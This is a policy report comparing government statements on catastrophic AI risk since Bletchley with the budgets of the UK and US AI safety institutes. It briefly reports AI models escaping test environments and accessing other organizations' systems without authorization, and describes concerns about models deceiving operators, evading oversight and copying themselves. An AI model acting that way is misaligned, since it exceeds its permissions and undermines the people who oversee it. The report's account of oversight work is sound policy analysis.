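# Government statements on catastrophic AI risk compared with the budgets of AI safety institutes

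## What is being compared, and what counts as a budget?

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests and studies advanced artificial intelligence for a government. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement on the most capable AI models, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that such models could do catastrophic harm and put "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research" on their common agenda. The institutes are the most direct product of that promise, so their budgets are an obvious way to judge how far governments have acted on it.

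The same governments also pay to make AI more powerful and to get people to use it. These sums are hard to compare because one announcement may cover a single year and another five, and some of the money has only been proposed.

### Frontier AI and the institutes

The declaration uses the term *frontier AI* for general-purpose models (systems that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject) that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and for narrower systems whose abilities could cause harm. The word "today's" means that the standard rises as models improve. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026, and an institute has to start testing afresh with each new generation. The older abilities don't go away either. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent models that anyone can download and run, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek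 V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the fullest early account of what an institute is for. It was published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that housed the British institute until 2026. The new body would test AI systems, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Testers check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. They attack its safeguards by hand or with automated tools. They also study manipulation, bias and other effects on society, and look for signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to copy itself or deceive its operators.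 The research is partly meant to make up for the weakness of the tests. DSIT conceded that evaluators may underestimate what a model can do and may be unable to assure anyone that its safeguards work.

Institutes also advise ministers, and the British one makes grants to outside researchers, so not all of its budget pays for its own laboratory. For example, on 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), by a member of that committee, reproduces a passage in which the institute warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, with evidence that this speeds up development.

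AI safety institutes usually lack the power to stop a model's release. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the British institute "is not a regulator" and would neither designate any system as safe nor be responsible for release decisions. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and tests commercial models under voluntary agreements with their developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the bloc's AI law, is the main exception.

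A modest budget may reflect a narrow mandate as well as a low estimate of the danger. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), cited the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors, as a precedent for building expert public institutions, and said the institute had over a hundred technical staff. But the factory inspectors had to enforce a law in thousands of mills, whereas a body that tests the models of a handful of developers and reports on them can be fairly small and still do everything its government has asked.

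### From Bletchley to December 2026

The names and the ministries have changed often enough to confuse anyone who searches for a budget line.

- In November 2023 Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the US commerce secretary promised, in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, that a US AI Safety Institute would work with it "in lockstep".
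- South Korea hosted a second summit in May 2024, France a third in February 2025 and India a fourth in February 2026.
- In February 2025 Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name.
- In June 2025 the next US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and left it inside NIST, as reported by MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.
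- On 22 July 2026 the British government moved its institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the center of government, and shared out DSIT's functions among other departments, a reshuffle that the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) describes.
- On 29 September 2026 President Trump published an accord on voluntary safety practices that six AI companies had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.
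- The White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI in general, on the same day, as reported by Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.
- That autumn the American center took the new term into its own name and became CAISSI.
- On 24 October 2026 the British finance ministry announced more money for the UK institute as part of a wider AI package.
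- On 30 November 2026 Burnham argued that humans must always retain control over AI systems, the message of the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).
- He also wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

For simplicity, "the UK institute" and "the US center" mean these two bodies at any date, whatever their names at the time.

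### Safety money and other AI money

Britain drew a usable line between AI safety and other AI work in 2023. Its taskforce had done both, but Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that only the safety research and testing moved to the new institute. The ministry kept the work of finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's own AI capabilities.

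Safety institute budgets are compared here with two other kinds of public spending on AI. *Capability spending* is public money for AI research, computing power, models and companies, meant to make AI more powerful or to develop more of it domestically. Examples include a supercomputer for AI researchers and Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in domestic AI companies. *Adoption spending* is public money to get AI used in public services, firms, science or the armed forces. Since July 2026 the Cabinet Office has been responsible for both the UK institute and AI adoption in the public sector, so a total for its AI work would mix safety money with adoption money.

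Some spending is neither clearly for safety nor clearly for adoption. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 package that includes new money for the institute, an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats, and a National Cyber Shield that will use it to defend computer networks. The lab and the shield guard against dangers that AI may worsen, but they are also uses of AI, and neither is meant to test frontier models. They need a separate line in the comparison, because counting them as safety spending would soon stretch the term to cover a good part of national security, and counting them as adoption would make the government look more careless than it is.

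The US center raises the opposite difficulty, since some of its work has little to do with safety. NIST has also asked it to compare American AI with that of adversaries and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In *NIST Budget Update*, two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), explain why the center should have more money, putting faster innovation and American dominance of the market first, and tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats second. Counting the center's whole budget as safety money therefore overstates US spending on safety, but no published breakdown allows a more precise figure.

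Companies also give governments *in-kind support*, which is help other than money, such as computing power and early or free access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic are backing the AI Biosecurity Lab with model credits worth up to £200 million, presumably at the companies' own prices. Such help can be valuable to a small public body, but the budget totals exclude it because no parliament voted for it and a company can withdraw it.

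### How a budget figure misleads

The most common mistake is to compare a multi-year total with a single year's budget. Suppose country A announces 100 million for its institute over five years, while country B gives its institute 30 million a year. Comparing 100 with 30 makes A's funding look more than three times as large as B's, but A's averages 20 million a year, a third less than B's.

Official tables make it easy to confuse a yearly budget with a multi-year total. In its research plans, DSIT (2025) printed yearly columns and a four-year total on the same row, so the UK institute's planned budget appears correctly as both £60 million and £240 million. A sum with no stated period is worse, because readers can't convert it to a yearly figure. In October 2026, the Treasury announced "an additional £120 million" for the institute without giving a number of years, although the same announcement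 gives the money for studying AI's effect on jobs "per year". The £120 million could mean £30 million a year for four years or the full amount in a single year.

Errors in American figures more often concern whether the money exists. A *request* is what the president asks Congress for. An *authorization* is what a law permits an agency to do or to spend. An *appropriation* is what Congress actually provides, and only an appropriation gives an agency money. NIST sends its proposal to the Department of Commerce, which submits a request to the White House budget office, and the president then sends a budget to Congress. The House and the Senate each write a version, called a markup, and reconcile the two before the president signs the result into law.

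A budget request can change substantially as it moves through Congress. For NIST as a whole in fiscal year 2027, Gates and Szakal showed a request of $854 million and a House markup of about $1,300 million, roughly 50% more. The plan in the same slides to raise the US center's budget from $11 million to $28 million is also a request, not money Congress has appropriated. An authorization can also be mistaken for funding. A bill text of June 2026 from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST within 60 days of the bill becoming law. That would give such a center a firmer legal footing, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money to run it.

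A rise in the parent agency's budget is also weak evidence that the center's budget rose. NIST's total budget grew by 60 percent between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, but nearly all of the increase was money that members of Congress directed to particular projects, many of them outside NIST. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell slightly.

In Britain the uncertainty is usually about whether a body will spend the amount announced. An *allocation* is the money the government plans for a body, and the *outturn* is what the body actually spends. DSIT cautioned that its allocations "should be treated as a guide" and may not match outturn, because the department moves money between years when projects run late and takes it away from programs that underspend. The reorganization of July 2026 makes the two figures harder to compare for the UK institute, because DSIT made the 2026/27 allocation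 but the outturn will probably appear in another department's accounts.

Budgets can be given in *cash terms*, which count pounds or dollars as they stand, or in *real terms*, which adjust for inflation. A budget that is flat in cash terms shrinks in real terms when prices rise. If an institute receives 100 million every year and prices rise by 3 percent a year, the fourth year's 100 million buys what about 92 million bought in the first. DSIT plans to increase its total research budget in real terms up to 2029/30 but keep the UK institute's allocation flat in cash terms from 2026/27.

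Finally, governments often announce the same money more than once. The Treasury published its AI package on 24 October 2026 as a preview of the Budget on 28 October. Someone adding up press notices could easily count the institute's £120 million twice and get £240 million, which coincidentally matches the four-year total in the older plans.

### The accounting rule

From here on, each budget figure is for a single named year. If a government has published only a multi-year total, this report gives that total and the annual average. If the government has not specified a period, the report states the assumption behind any annual figure. It uses actual spending (outturn) rather than allocation when both are available. It labels requests and authorizations as such and does not count them as money provided. Figures are in cash terms unless the text specifies real terms.

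This report gives amounts in the original currency first, then in US dollars. It converts pounds at $1.34, based on *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News, October 2026), which converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million. Using the same rate for all years keeps exchange-rate changes from looking like budget changes. It does not correct for differences in pay, and the same team of engineers costs more in San Francisco than in London.

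Fiscal years differ between countries. The British year 2026/27 runs from April 2026 to March 2027, and the American fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026, so the two share only six months. This hardly matters when budgets change slowly, but when a government doubles or halves an institute's money in a single year, the mismatch can change which country appears to have the larger budget.

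## What have governments said about catastrophe from AI?

Governments agreed on texts about advanced AI at four international summits between November 2023 and February 2026. The American and British governments issued their own statements in the autumn of 2026. Of these texts, only the Bletchley Declaration and the New Delhi Declaration were endorsed by all three of the United States, Britain and China.

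| Date | Text | Who agreed to it | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | yes |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | no | no | yes |
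| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and international organizations at first | yes | yes | yes |
| Sept 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | the US president and six AI companies | yes | – | – |
| Nov 2026 | Statements by the prime minister and the UK institute | Britain alone | – | yes | – |

All of these are political statements. None is a treaty, and a signatory that ignores its promises pays no penalty.

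### Bletchley, November 2023

The word "catastrophic" comes from one sentence of the Bletchley Declaration, published on the UK government's website, which warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. Deliberate harm means misuse, and the signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Unintentional harm includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where a system does something its developers did not want and they may be unable to stop it. The Bletchley Declaration attributes both dangers partly to the fact that the models' capabilities were not fully understood and were therefore hard to predict.

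An unusual range of countries accepted that sentence, including both China and the United States, as well as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

The commitments are weaker than the warning. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. Each would also develop its own policies to suit the risks, including better tests and the public-sector capability that the safety institutes were meant to supply. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in a fairly short text, and the signatories accepted that national approaches might differ. They said that developers of frontier models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

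No signatory promised money. The signatories mention money spent on technology only once, citing accelerating investment as one reason to study the risks urgently.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit produced three documents, which all appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration and an annex on safety science. The next day a larger group of ministers agreed a longer statement. Twenty-five of the 28 countries at Bletchley backed it, along with two new ones, Mexico and New Zealand. Brazil, China and Ireland are not listed, although Ireland belongs to the EU, which signed.

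The word "catastrophic" appears in none of the three documents. The leaders wrote of a "broad range of risks", and the ministers used the milder word "severe" eight times. But the ministers were much more exact about how the harm could come about. They said a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. It could also evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers included a model's "propensity", or tendency, to do these things as well as its capability. An evaluator can design tests from that list, which is hard to do from the words "catastrophic harm".

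The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe unless someone reduced it. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France, which makes this one of the few promises in these texts that an outsider could check.

In Seoul, the leaders backed efforts to "create or expand" safety institutes and wanted them to form a network. The annex lists what the members might exchange, including test methods, data and information about incidents. The leaders gave no funding figure for the institutes. The only reference to public investment in the Seoul documents concerns spending on AI capability and adoption. In their passage on innovation, the ministers recognized that governments have a role in prioritizing "financial investment, R&D, and workforce development for AI innovation".

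### Paris, February 2025

The third summit's statement dropped the warning about severe harm. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada is mostly about access to AI, competition, jobs, energy use and the needs of developing countries. In one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the text. The statement does not include the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose by then, and it does not mention the safety institutes.

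The Paris signatories did commit to some concrete projects. Some of them launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, with help on data, computing power and financing. The signatories also welcomed an observatory for AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They reaffirmed a plan for a global dialogue and an independent scientific panel under the United Nations. The text gives no funding amounts for any of these projects.

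The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's statement, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. Their reasons differed. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

Despite Britain's refusal, its ministers still expressed concern about control of AI. In a 2025 letter to both Houses of Parliament about the newly renamed institute, Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He added that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks but could not ignore them.

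### New Delhi, February 2026

The New Delhi Declaration, from the fourth summit, is very broad and has more supporters than any earlier summit text. It had endorsements from 88 countries and international organizations by 21 February 2026, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). They included Russia, which had backed none of the earlier summit texts. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

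One of the declaration's seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras, is "secure and trusted AI." The other six cover wider access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, science, social empowerment, skills, and resilient and efficient systems. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

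Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the agreement nonbinding and the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said his country secured more than $250 billion in investment commitments for AI infrastructure at the summit, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. None of the declaration's seven pillars pledges funding for safety testing.

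### The White House Accord, September 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had put requirements on developers. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the new order as a return to the policy he had revoked.

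The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. No foreign government is a party to it. Trump signed it with senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
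2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers what companies should check but barely addresses how bad a failure could be. The hacking clause was a response to earlier incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar test incidents. Seven months after New Delhi, it seemed outdated to describe AI dangers as "theoretical".

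Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The companies do the work in all four layers, so the accord needs very little public money. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

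The signatories and their allies disagreed about how much they had achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono welcomed the voluntary approach but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

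Anthropic used the bluntest language of that week when it warned investors, in a leaked prospectus for a share offering, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu notes. Companies that sell shares have a legal incentive to list every serious danger, so the phrase is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic considers such an outcome. Still, "existential" is a stronger word than the Bletchley governments had used.

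### The British statements of November 2026

Burnham's own language on AI changed within about two months. In September 2026 he acknowledged "risks to national security" when members of Parliament asked him about AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The questions followed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction and in ways people might not be able to control. He wanted nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control.

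The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about the risks. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have good reason to trust that AI serves useful ends and is kept from bad actors. Burnham hopes the G20 will adopt these ideas in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact". The Straits Times reports that he admitted the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027, so the UK institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

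AI developers can still choose whether to meet most of the new duties. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered to have the institute evaluate their models. His promised Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organizations to report serious attacks within 24 hours and impose tougher fines on those that don't comply. But it covers essential services, data centers and IT providers, which are the likely victims of an AI-assisted attack, and states no duties specifically for frontier model developers.

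Burnham's statement is also unusual because it includes funding figures. It cites £500 million (about $670 million) from the Budget, on top of £200 million (about $270 million) from the last Spending Review. The £500 million is for testing frontier AI, for cyber defenses that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The statement doesn't give a period or a breakdown, so readers can't work out the institute's budget from it.

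The evidence behind the statement came from a four-page letter that the two directors of the AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent to Burnham. He had it published on the day he spoke. The Straits Times report quotes its main judgments:

- The prospect of self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies now use AI in building new models.
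- Today's safety techniques have "significant limitations", and nobody has reliable evidence that they would be good enough for much stronger models.
- If development continues as it is, AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to supervise and control it. The directors believe this but "remain highly uncertain".

The directors' second judgment is that nobody has the evidence to show whether the techniques will work well on stronger models or fail badly. DSIT had admitted similar doubts about its own tests in 2023. In 2026 the institute extended those doubts to safety techniques in general, when it thought models were improving faster.

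Burnham also told the committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI had probably helped the attackers who forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline. Investigators were still looking into that attack. Both examples support the worry about misuse, but they are weak evidence about loss of control, the main subject of his statement.

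### How the language weakened and returned

The summits' joint language went from "catastrophic" in 2023 to "severe" in 2024 and "information integrity" in 2025. Concern about control returned in 2026, but Burnham's published statement refers to "huge risks" and a "dangerous tipping point" and does not use "catastrophic". The passage he read from the institute's letter ends with "potentially significant consequences for harm", which is milder than the Bletchley wording. The claim about timing, however, became stronger. The Bletchley governments described potential harm from the most capable models, whereas the institute described where current development could lead and thought the danger had moved closer within months.

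Both the current and previous British governments have acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI and supported work to reduce it, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. In a House of Lords exchange in January 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a speaker quoted the AI Security Institute's warning that a worst case could bring "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI. The minister replied that the government took the institute's research very seriously. On 30 June 2026, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety, which the institute describes as a commitment to understand the risks rigorously and manage them.

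The weakening was therefore mainly in the joint texts, and it probably reflects who wrote them as much as what governments believed. The host of a summit has a large say in its agenda. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. A text that dozens of governments must accept also tends to use words that none of them objects to. The Paris statement alone does not show that its 58 countries had become less worried, especially since many of them had signed the Bletchley Declaration 15 months before.

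### Possibility, probability and extinction

"There is potential for" catastrophe means that a catastrophe is possible, so a government can sign that sentence whether it thinks the chance is one in ten or one in a million. If a disaster would kill a million people, a one-in-ten chance means 100,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means one. The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts and Burnham's statement contain no probabilities, only words such as "may", "could" and "potential".

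The institute's directors went slightly further by indicating how confident they were, writing "we believe, though remain highly uncertain." But they still said only that capabilities *could* outrun control. They gave no figure for how likely that is or how likely it would be to end in disaster.

Numerical estimates of the risk have come from individuals outside government. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, believes there is a greater than 10% chance that AI could pose a "species-ending risk" within ten years, according to AJ Bell. This is one person's judgment, and Burnham did not adopt it when MPs questioned him about the subject. Governments have a respectable reason for not giving numbers. The House of Lords Library says the likelihood, nature and timing of loss-of-control incidents are highly uncertain, and an official figure could imply knowledge that nobody has. But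 without one, readers cannot work out from the declarations how much a government ought to spend.

The texts are equally vague about whose lives are at risk. The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts do not mention extinction, and neither does Burnham's statement of 30 November. "Catastrophic" could mean anything from a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across a country to the death of everyone.

None of those four mentions future generations either. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, did say that the agreement would help secure the long-term future of "our children and grandchildren", but the signatories put nothing like that in the text. Only the New Delhi preamble mentions future generations. In the version that NewsX published, the participants wrote that today's choices "will shape the AI-enabled world that future generations will inherit", but they did not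 address whether those generations will exist. The other texts are most naturally read as concerning people who are alive now or soon will be. This matters for budgets, because someone who counts all the people who might ever live will think extinction vastly worse than a disaster that humanity survives.

### Did shared language have to come first?

In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum just after the declaration came out, one commenter rated the wording "maybe B+". The commenter was pleased with the number and importance of the countries that signed, but pointed out that the declaration did not mention AI takeover or human extinction. They hoped that "international agreements with teeth" would follow.

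The same objection was still current in 2026. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a parliamentarian asked the British government in a letter published by UK Parliament whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether it was considering new legal requirements. Developers are also free to refuse the UK institute the access it depends on, and Anthropic reportedly kept a model from it.

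The British government answered that countries first had to agree on what the problem was. Reporting to Parliament on the summit, it described the Bletchley Declaration as an "initial" agreement and presented it alongside more practical results: the government had launched the first safety institute, companies had published their safety policies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. In a press release, it also stressed shared responsibility and a process for later cooperation. UKTN's *World leaders sign the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) similarly called the agreement a "starting point".

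This defense was reasonable in 2023. Governments that disagreed on whether frontier AI was dangerous could hardly have agreed on limits for it, and a demand for binding rules might well have kept China or the United States from signing. But the defense also implies that firmer commitments should come later, and that has only partly happened. The Seoul ministers described severe risks more precisely and made a plan for thresholds, but the Paris signatories did not continue that work. Three years after Bletchley, Burnham was still asking other governments to accept a basic principle. Existing binding rules, such as the EU's AI law, have come from legislatures.

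His proposed compact has the same membership problem. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs both the United States and China to join. China did not sign the Seoul texts, which have the most precise language on control, but both countries signed the much broader New Delhi text. The Bletchley Declaration is still their clearest written agreement that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, and it includes no promise of spending from either country.

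## What does Britain spend on its AI Security Institute?

Britain allocated £66 million (about $88 million) to its AI Security Institute for 2025/26 and planned to give it £60 million (about $80 million) in each of the next four years. In October 2026 the Treasury promised another £120 million (about $161 million) but didn't say what period it would cover. If spread evenly over those four years, the extra money would raise the yearly budget to £90 million (about $121 million).

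### The taskforce's £100 million

The institute grew out of a taskforce that received an initial £100 million (about $134 million) from the government in 2023. It is unclear how many years that sum was meant to cover. If it covered 2023/24 and 2024/25, the average was £50 million a year, and the budget rose by about a third in 2025/26. If it covered only one year, the budget fell by about a third. Two years seems more likely, because a new team that still had to hire staff would have struggled to spend £100 million in a few months.

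Another reason the £100 million is a poor baseline is that the institute took over only the taskforce's safety work. So it would be misleading to say that Britain cut its AI safety budget from £100 million to £60 million.

### Four flat years

In its June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, the Treasury gave the institute £240 million (about $322 million) of the £2 billion for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, DSIT published the yearly amounts, which were £60 million for each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. According to a footnote, the funding reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations". In 2025, the government therefore expected the institute to stay about the same size until 2030, however much the models it tests improved.

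The budget falls by £6 million in cash terms, or 9 percent, all of it in the first year. The footnote does not explain why the same operations would cost less.

The cut is larger after adjusting for inflation. The lower assumption here is 2 percent a year, the Bank of England's target. The higher assumption, 3 percent, allows for the costs that HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) attributes to the conflict in the Middle East and the war in Ukraine. Neither assumption is an official forecast.

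| Year | Planned budget | In 2025/26 prices, at 2% inflation | In 2025/26 prices, at 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66.0m | £66.0m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £58.8m | £58.3m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £57.7m | £56.6m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £56.5m | £54.9m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £55.4m | £53.3m |

By 2029/30 the institute's budget would buy 16 percent less than in 2025/26 at the lower inflation rate and 19 percent less at the higher one. General inflation is only a rough guide, because the institute mostly needs specialists and computing power, whose costs can change quite differently from food or fuel prices.

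Of the nine lines in DSIT's table of research spending, only the institute and Britain's contributions to EU programs get less money in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. DSIT attributed the fall in EU contributions to the winding down of a guarantee scheme and an expected automatic correction to what Britain pays. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which supports ambitious long-term research, rises from £184 million to £400 million over the same period.

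The institute has the smallest of the nine budgets in the table, which adds up to more than £13 billion for 2026/27. Cutting it by £6 million saves almost nothing by comparison, so officials are more likely to have thought the institute was already about the right size than to have cut it to save money. They made that judgment before the AI security incidents of 2026, and the Treasury revised it within about a year.

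### The package of October 2026

The finance minister, John Healey, announced most of his AI package on 24 October 2026 and the rest in his Budget speech four days later. HM Treasury published the main security items. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists the smaller items, and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), a report for the newspaper City AM, lists the Budget-day additions.

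| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| **Announced on 24 October** | |
| AI Security Institute: testing, research and technical standards | £120m ($161m) |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative: £100m for the AI Biosecurity Lab, £65m for monitoring pathogens and developing countermeasures | £165m ($221m) |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre: AI tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70m ($94m) |
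| National Cyber Shield: AI agents for cyber defense, including a £25m challenge fund | £60m ($80m) |
| Sovereign AI Fund: investment in British AI companies | £60m ($80m) |
| Research and procurement | £60m ($80m) |
| Local partnerships | £30m ($40m) |
| AI Economics Institute, over three years | £23m ($31m) |
| Chip-design academy | £18m ($24m) |
| AI challenge prize | £15m ($20m) |
| **Added on 28 October** | |
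| National Agentic Security Unit: detecting and responding to AI agents that escape their intended controls | £40m ($54m) |
| Cyber security for hospitals, schools and local authorities | £24m ($32m) |

EconoTimes calculated that the ten items of 24 October come to £621 million, which is not an official government total. The two additions bring that to £685 million (about $918 million). Koopman puts the whole package at more than £700 million. The difference may come from the £10 million a year for research on AI and jobs, which the table leaves out because the Treasury did not say for how many years it would pay.

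The institute receives £120 million of the £685 million, a little over a sixth. This is the second-largest item, after biosecurity. Most of the other security money is for defending people and computer networks against attackers, some of whom will use AI.

The £500 million that Burnham cited in his statement of 30 November was probably rounded up from £479 million, the total of the four main security items and the two Budget-day additions. If so, about a quarter of the money is for the institute.

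The National Agentic Security Unit is the new body whose work is closest to the institute's. It will develop ways to monitor rogue agents (AI systems that act on their own and have escaped their operators' control) and to respond when something goes wrong. The institute studies whether models can behave this way, mostly before release, while the unit is meant to detect such behaviour in real use. The unit's £40 million is separate from the institute's £120 million.

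The in-kind support from OpenAI and Anthropic is also separate. All of it goes to the AI Biosecurity Lab, and it includes credits, access to relevant models and, from Anthropic, technical support.

### How the £120 million might be spread

Koopman's report on the Budget gave no period for the institute's £120 million either, so the table shows two plausible cases.

| Year | Plan before October 2026 | £120m spread over four years | £120m spread over two years |
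|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | £60m | £90m | £60m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £90m | £120m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £90m | £120m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £90m | £60m |
| Total | £240m | £360m | £360m |

How long the new money could run depends on how the Treasury classifies it. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, which asks Parliament to approve changes to the department's budget, says the 2025 Spending Review set investment budgets up to 2029/30 but day-to-day budgets only up to 2028/29. Research counts as investment, so if the Treasury treats the new money as research, it could run for four years, like the original £240 million. If the Treasury treats it as day-to-day spending, only two full financial years remain after the Budget.

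If the money is spread over four years, the institute's budget is 36 percent higher in cash terms than in 2025/26. In 2029/30 it is still about a quarter higher in real terms, assuming 2 percent inflation. But the institute would have only the five months between the Budget and the end of March 2027 to spend the first £30 million.

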